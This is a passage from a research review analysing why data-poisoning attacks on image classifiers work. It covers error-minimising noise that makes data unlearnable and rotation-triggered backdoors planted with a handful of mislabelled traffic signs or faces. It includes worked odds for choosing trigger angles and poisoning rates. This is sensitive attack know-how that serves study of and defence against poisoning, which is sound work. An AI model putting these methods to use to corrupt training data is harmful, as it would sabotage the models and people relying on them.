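$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, which is about 2.3 for ten equally common classes. The last term measures how well the available classifiers can distinguish the two distributions of features. A network that fits the poisoned data has a small $R_{\text{poison}}$, so less shared information raises the limit on its clean error.

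Raising an upper limit only allows the error to be higher, so the theorem does not show that the network must fail. The limit may also be too loose to matter, because $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The formula cannot rule out any error rate unless the mutual information is above 2. The reported estimates lie between 0.50 and 0.71, although they measure a simplified version of the quantity.

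The assumptions are also hard to meet. Within each class, the clean features must follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), and so must the shift that the noise causes in them. The final features of a standard ResNet-18 are never negative, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. The shift must also vary enough from picture to picture, which may not happen when each class has one fixed pattern. Zhu, Miao and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the features to meet this condition.

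Their own tests of countermeasures include a clear exception, in which similar drops in estimated information came with very different drops in accuracy. When a developer compressed the pictures before training, MI-UE lowered the information by 0.0732 and accuracy by only 1.36 points. Without a countermeasure, error-minimising noise lowered the information by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70.28 points. Under adversarial training, the same noise lowered the information by 0.0731 and accuracy by 0.53 points. Adversarial training changes the baseline, because even random noise then has a larger effect on the information, but compression barely changes the baseline.

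An experiment by Zhu, Miao and colleagues gives better evidence that mutual information plays a causal role. They added a penalty on mutual information to the calculation of error-minimising noise. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%, and the estimated mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336. But the penalty may also make the noise easier to learn, so the experiment does not isolate mutual information as the cause.

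Mutual information is also hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features. Zhu, Miao and colleagues reduced the features to single numbers along random directions, estimated the information between those numbers and averaged the results. They repeated this with four estimators, including one based on a neural network. The values differed but followed a similar trend. But all four estimators relied on the same reduction, so they would all miss any information lost in that step.

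For now, mutual information describes the failure better than it explains it. A network that relies on noise will produce different features for clean and poisoned pictures, whatever made it rely on the noise. Researchers can also measure those features only after training the network, so they cannot use mutual information to predict which pattern it will learn.

### The loss landscape

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) examines the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's parameters. Small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss where the landscape is flat, but raise it quickly where the landscape is sharp. Measuring sharpness can reveal differences between networks that fit their training data equally well.

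Adding noise to the training pictures changes the loss landscape, so clean and poisoned training will inevitably differ somewhat. The landscape's shape explains the failure only if it lets us predict which parameters training reaches and how they perform on clean pictures. A low, flat region for poisoned pictures is not enough, because the same parameters can have a high loss when the noise is missing.

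## Why can a rotation be learned as a trigger, and does one explanation cover both attacks?

Image classifiers often fail on tilted or shifted pictures even when their training data is not poisoned. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test pictures by up to 30° in either direction and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. In one test they applied a single random change to each picture. In another they tried a grid of up to 775 changes per picture and counted it as correct only if the network got every version right.

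The table gives the results as percentages. Without any change, the networks labelled 92.62% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 75.96% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

| Change | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 88.54 | 66.17 | 73.24 | 60.42 |
| Rotation | 75.36 | 24.71 | 67.90 | 44.98 |
| Both | 60.93 | 2.80 | 63.39 | 31.42 |

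A lack of rotated training examples explains more of the errors on rotated pictures than the loss of the pictures' corners does. When Engstrom and colleagues put each picture on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in view, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 6.55%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised it to 58.90%, although on ImageNet worst-case accuracy rose only to 32.90%.

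Random search finds more of these failures than gradient search does. Ten random tries per picture cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20.13%, while a 200-step gradient search only cut it to 62.69%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the gradient search gets stuck.

### What poisoning adds

The failures of a clean network vary from picture to picture. Engstrom and colleagues found that even for one picture, the angles that fool the network are scattered among angles it classifies correctly. Poisoning trains the network to give the attacker's chosen label to many different pictures rotated by about the same angle. In the traffic-sign tests of Xu and colleagues, a clean network rarely gave the target label to rotated signs, while a poisoned one almost always did.

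Wu and colleagues see their attack as amplifying the existing weakness, and it did tend to succeed more at angles where a clean network had a higher loss. But a network may handle an angle quite well and still be open to a backdoor there. On traffic signs, an average loss above 0.1 was enough for a good trigger. A network that mislabels a sign gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least 0.69 on that sign. A network with an average loss of 0.1 can therefore mislabel at most about one sign in seven.

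Larger angles are also rarer in the training data, so the link between loss and success does not prove that one causes the other. Other evidence is mixed. Rotation failed as a trigger for MeshCNN, which should have a low loss on rotated objects because it describes 3D shapes by properties that rotation does not change. But the faint checkerboard pattern probably also has little effect on a clean network's loss, and twenty altered pictures were enough to make it a trigger.

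### Can a network tell the angle?

A rotation backdoor works only if the network's internal features change with the angle, and they can change even when its answers stay correct. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested four image encoders, the parts of vision-language models that turn pictures into features. As they rotated printed and handwritten characters, the features generally became less similar to those of the upright versions, though the decline was not steady for every script.

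They also showed complete models two pictures and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, recognised 99% of the rotated copies when the pictures were photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, but only 53.42% when they were printed letters turned by 10° to 90°. Performance on familiar photographs therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model handles rotation in general.

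Networks can also learn to estimate the angle itself. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026), the best network had an average error of 0.81° after training on fewer than 1,500 photographs. But some of that precision came from the faint grid that JPEG blocks leave in a picture, which turns with the picture when it is rotated digitally. A network trained on a larger collection had an average error of 2.84°. The error rose to 24.45° when Woehrer saved the rotated test pictures as JPEGs again, which added an upright grid over the old one.

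A digitally poisoned network might use the same grid as its trigger and ignore the object, but two results are evidence against this for traffic signs. First, the grid in a photograph stays upright however far the sign is turned, yet outdoor photographs still set off the backdoor at angles of 30° or more. Second, a 90° rotation was among the best triggers, and a network could not detect it from the grid, which looks the same after a quarter turn. The grid could still have made some of the other digital attacks look stronger than they were.

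### Which group did the picture come from?

To explain how the network responds to different angles, Wu and colleagues treat its decision as a guess about a picture's origin. Clean pictures lean slightly in either direction, and they assume that the angles follow a bell curve $D$ centred on 0° with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker takes pictures that already lean a little and rotates them by $\beta$. Their angles then follow a bell curve $D_b$ with the same spread, centred on $\beta$. If a share $\rho$ of the training pictures is poisoned, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a picture at angle $x$ has the target label:

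$$P(\text{target}\mid x)=\frac{\rho D_b(x)}{(1-\rho)D(x)+\rho D_b(x)}.$$

The paper prints $\rho D(x)$ as the last term of the denominator. This must be a misprint, because the probability could then be greater than 1.

It is easier to see what happens from the odds, the probability of the target label divided by that of the correct one. The denominators cancel, and putting in the two bell curves gives

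$$\frac{\rho D_b(x)}{(1-\rho)D(x)}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2-(x-\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(2x-\beta)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose 1% of the pictures are poisoned, the trigger is 15° and the spread is 5°. There are 99 clean pictures for every poisoned one, so the fraction in front is 1/99.

| Angle | Exponent | Poisoned density ÷ clean density | Odds of target label | Probability of target label |
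|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 15° | 4.5 | 90 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 20° | 7.5 | 1,808 | 18.3 | 95% |

A rotation of 15° is 90 times as common among poisoned pictures as among clean ones, but there are 99 times as many clean pictures, so a picture rotated by 15° is almost as likely to be poisoned as clean. Another 5° multiplies the odds that it is poisoned by about 20, because clean pictures become rare much faster than poisoned ones as the angle grows.

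An attacker should therefore do better by turning the sign slightly further at test time than in training. Wu and colleagues' experiment agrees with this, since a network poisoned at 15° was most vulnerable at 20°. But the spread of 5° is only illustrative, so the agreement supports the direction of the shift more than its size.

### Why the peak is not at 180°

In this model, the odds keep rising with the angle. Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the attack on the best possible classifier would be most successful at 180°. The attack's success on real networks peaks at a much smaller angle, which they attribute to a lack of examples at large angles.

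Mislabelled examples quickly become rare at larger angles. A 1% poisoning rate on the traffic-sign data means 396 mislabelled signs. About 63 of them would be rotated by more than 20° and nine by more than 25°, but on average fewer than one would be rotated by more than 30°. At 180° the network has no examples to learn from, so its answer depends on how it happens to extrapolate from smaller angles.

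To test their explanation, they gave every training picture an extra random tilt, which put more examples at large angles. The most effective test angle rose as they increased the tilt. But the formula predicts a shift even for a classifier with unlimited data. The odds are even at

$$x=\frac{\beta}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

which is about 15° in the example and 38° if the spread doubles to 10°. The result therefore fits the model but does not show that a lack of examples causes the early peak.

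The model is less accurate for large triggers. For a 90° trigger and a spread of 5°, it predicts even odds at a rotation of about 46°, but in the experiments most signs kept their correct labels until about 75°. It also predicts almost certain success for a 45° trigger at every poisoning rate tested, but the measured success rate was about 62% with 0.3% of the data poisoned and 89% with 3%. The model assumes a classifier that measures angles perfectly and is given both bell curves, whereas a real network has to learn all this from the pictures.

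### Room for a second rule

Wu and colleagues took the idea for their attack from a theory of when backdoors are possible. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study classifiers with two labels. They define memorization capacity, which measures how many extra rules a type of classifier can hold without making mistakes on clean data. Formally, it is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the classifier can assign any combination of labels while still labelling clean inputs correctly with probability 1.

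For example, suppose each input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first lies between −2 and 2, and the second is always 0 in clean data. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. A linear classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1+3x_2$ labels every clean input correctly, because $x_2=0$. If an attacker sets $x_2$ to 1, the sum becomes $x_1+3$, which is always positive, so the classifier labels every input positive. Testing on clean data cannot reveal this backdoor.

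If clean inputs filled the whole square from −2 to 2 in both directions, the same classifier would make mistakes. For example, the input (−1, 1) should be negative, but its score is −1 + 3 = 2. Any linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin but differs from the correct boundary would mislabel some clean inputs, so a backdoor couldn't be added without causing errors on clean data. In general, if clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions and the classes are separated by a clear gap, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least $d-s$ for triggers that add a fixed pattern.

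Manoj and Blum prove that an attack meeting their definition of success exists if the capacity for the available triggers is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. Their theory allows any change that leaves the true label the same, so it can include rotations. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

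Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the same number of poisoned examples is enough even if the clean dataset grows a thousandfold.

Taken literally, the theory is too strict for rotation. Even a few naturally tilted signs in the clean data would make the target label wrong with some small probability, which the definition does not allow. The bell curve in the angle model never reaches zero, so the two theories are not exactly consistent. In practice, a training set may contain no clean signs near 45°, in which case a network can learn the false rule without misclassifying any training picture.

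The theory is also little help in estimating how hard an attack is. For a network with millions of parameters, VC is so large that the formula would probably require more poisoned pictures than most datasets contain, but an attack using four mislabelled stop signs worked on most stop signs rotated by 45°. Memorization capacity does not predict which of several possible triggers a network will learn fastest, or how strong the trigger has to be.

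### Theories that measure the trigger

Later theories examine how strong a trigger must be. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study triggers that shift every input by the same amount. They find that success depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of clean data. For a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean inputs become rare fastest. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as in the example with $x_2=0$, even a tiny shift in that direction can work.

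A rotation changes different pictures by different amounts, so it is not a constant shift of the pixels. But Wang and colleagues' theory can also take a network's features as its input. If one feature recorded the angle, a rotation would shift it by about the same amount in every picture, and the theory would predict that angles beyond the normal range of tilt work better as triggers. No one has shown that poisoned networks contain such a feature.

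A rarer trigger is not always better. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) considers an attacker who can choose a strong trigger for training but must use a weaker one at test time. A strong training trigger makes the poisoned pictures easier to classify, which may reduce their influence on the model, while a weak one may affect the model too little. The face-recognition attacks of Wu and colleagues hint at something similar. With one mislabelled photograph, a 45° trigger worked on all ten test photographs with both networks, but a 90° trigger worked on only seven with one network and eight with the other. Ten photographs is a very small sample, and the experiment changed the training and test angles together.

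How a network learns also affects how easily it picks up a trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out exactly what happens when a single neuron with a quadratic response trains on poisoned clusters of points. When little of the data is poisoned, an attacker needs a much weaker trigger because the neuron can learn features. They conclude that security checks based on linear models can underestimate the danger. Their result may help explain why a few poisoned pictures are enough to plant a trigger, but clusters of points are far simpler than photographs of signs.

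### Do the same ideas explain the noise?

The theories of rarity and excess capacity describe backdoors, where triggered inputs are unfamiliar to the network. They apply to noise only if the roles are reversed, because clean pictures are the unfamiliar inputs for a network trained entirely on noisy ones.

Rarity helps explain why the noise attack depends so much on poisoning every training picture. Clean pictures correct the network when it relies on the noise, and if a fifth of the pictures are clean, there are enough of them for the network to learn well. But adding fresh random noise to each picture also leaves no clean ones, and it does little harm. Rarity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because it also matters whether the noise predicts the label.

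Rarity alone does not make a pattern an effective trigger. In the clean-label tests of Yang and colleagues, random noise almost never worked, even though natural pictures almost never contain a particular random pattern. A checkerboard of the same strength almost always worked.

Excess capacity explains how a backdoored network can keep its normal accuracy, since it has room for rules about both objects and rotation. When every training picture has noise, a large network could likewise learn rules about both objects and noise, and the training data would not determine which to use on clean pictures. But capacity cannot explain why one pattern per class ruins training and fresh random noise does not, because the network has the same capacity in both cases. Larger networks also did not resist the one-pixel shortcut any better than small ones.

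An experiment on small transformers in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) suggests when extra capacity does help. The network is trained to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. During training, it can often get the answer just from whether the largest number is odd or even. This shortcut fails for 3, 8, 5, 12 and 7, because the largest number is even but the sum, 35, is odd.

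Chou and Hoang trained 30 networks of each type and tested them on examples where the shortcut always failed. Of the two-layer networks with two attention heads, 23 reached a perfect score at some point when the shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples, and none did when it was right for half. Among single-layer networks with one head, the number of successes fell from ten to none as the shortcut became more reliable.

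They suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that follow it have almost no loss, and the remaining 10% dominate further training. A network with enough capacity can then learn the real rule. If noise identifies the label of every training image, there are no examples left to teach the real rule, which would explain why a larger network does no better. This is an inference from a toy task, but it agrees with what happens when part of an image dataset is clean.

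### How far the shortcut explanation goes

Earlier research cited by Chou and Hoang finds that which features a network uses depends on how reliably they predict the training labels (predictivity) and how easily the network can extract them (availability). Both attacks fit this explanation better than one based on rarity or capacity alone.

Bayes' rule gives how well a trigger predicts the label. One noise pattern per class predicts it perfectly, fresh random noise doesn't predict it at all, and a rotation predicts it better as the angle grows. Rarity matters for rotation because clean pictures at the same angle have correct labels, which makes the angle a less reliable clue. Augmentation that covers the trigger angle works by adding more of these clean pictures.

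Availability has no such formula. It has to explain why random noise and a checkerboard differ, and why autoregressive noise fails on fully connected networks even though it ruins ResNet-18. It may also explain why success with large rotation angles depends on the number of poisoned signs even though, going by the odds, a handful should be enough. As with simplicity bias, researchers learned how available each of these features was only by training a network on it, so the explanation did not predict the results.

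Even if a backdoor feature is predictive and easy to learn, that does not explain why a network applies it beyond the mislabelled training examples. After training with four mislabelled stop signs, the network applied the false label to most other stop signs at the same angle. In the face experiments, it even applied the rule to people who had no mislabelled photographs. A large network could have fitted its training data perfectly by memorising the four stop signs individually, without learning anything about rotation. The angle is equally predictive whether the network memorises the pictures or learns the angle, and the network has the capacity to do either.
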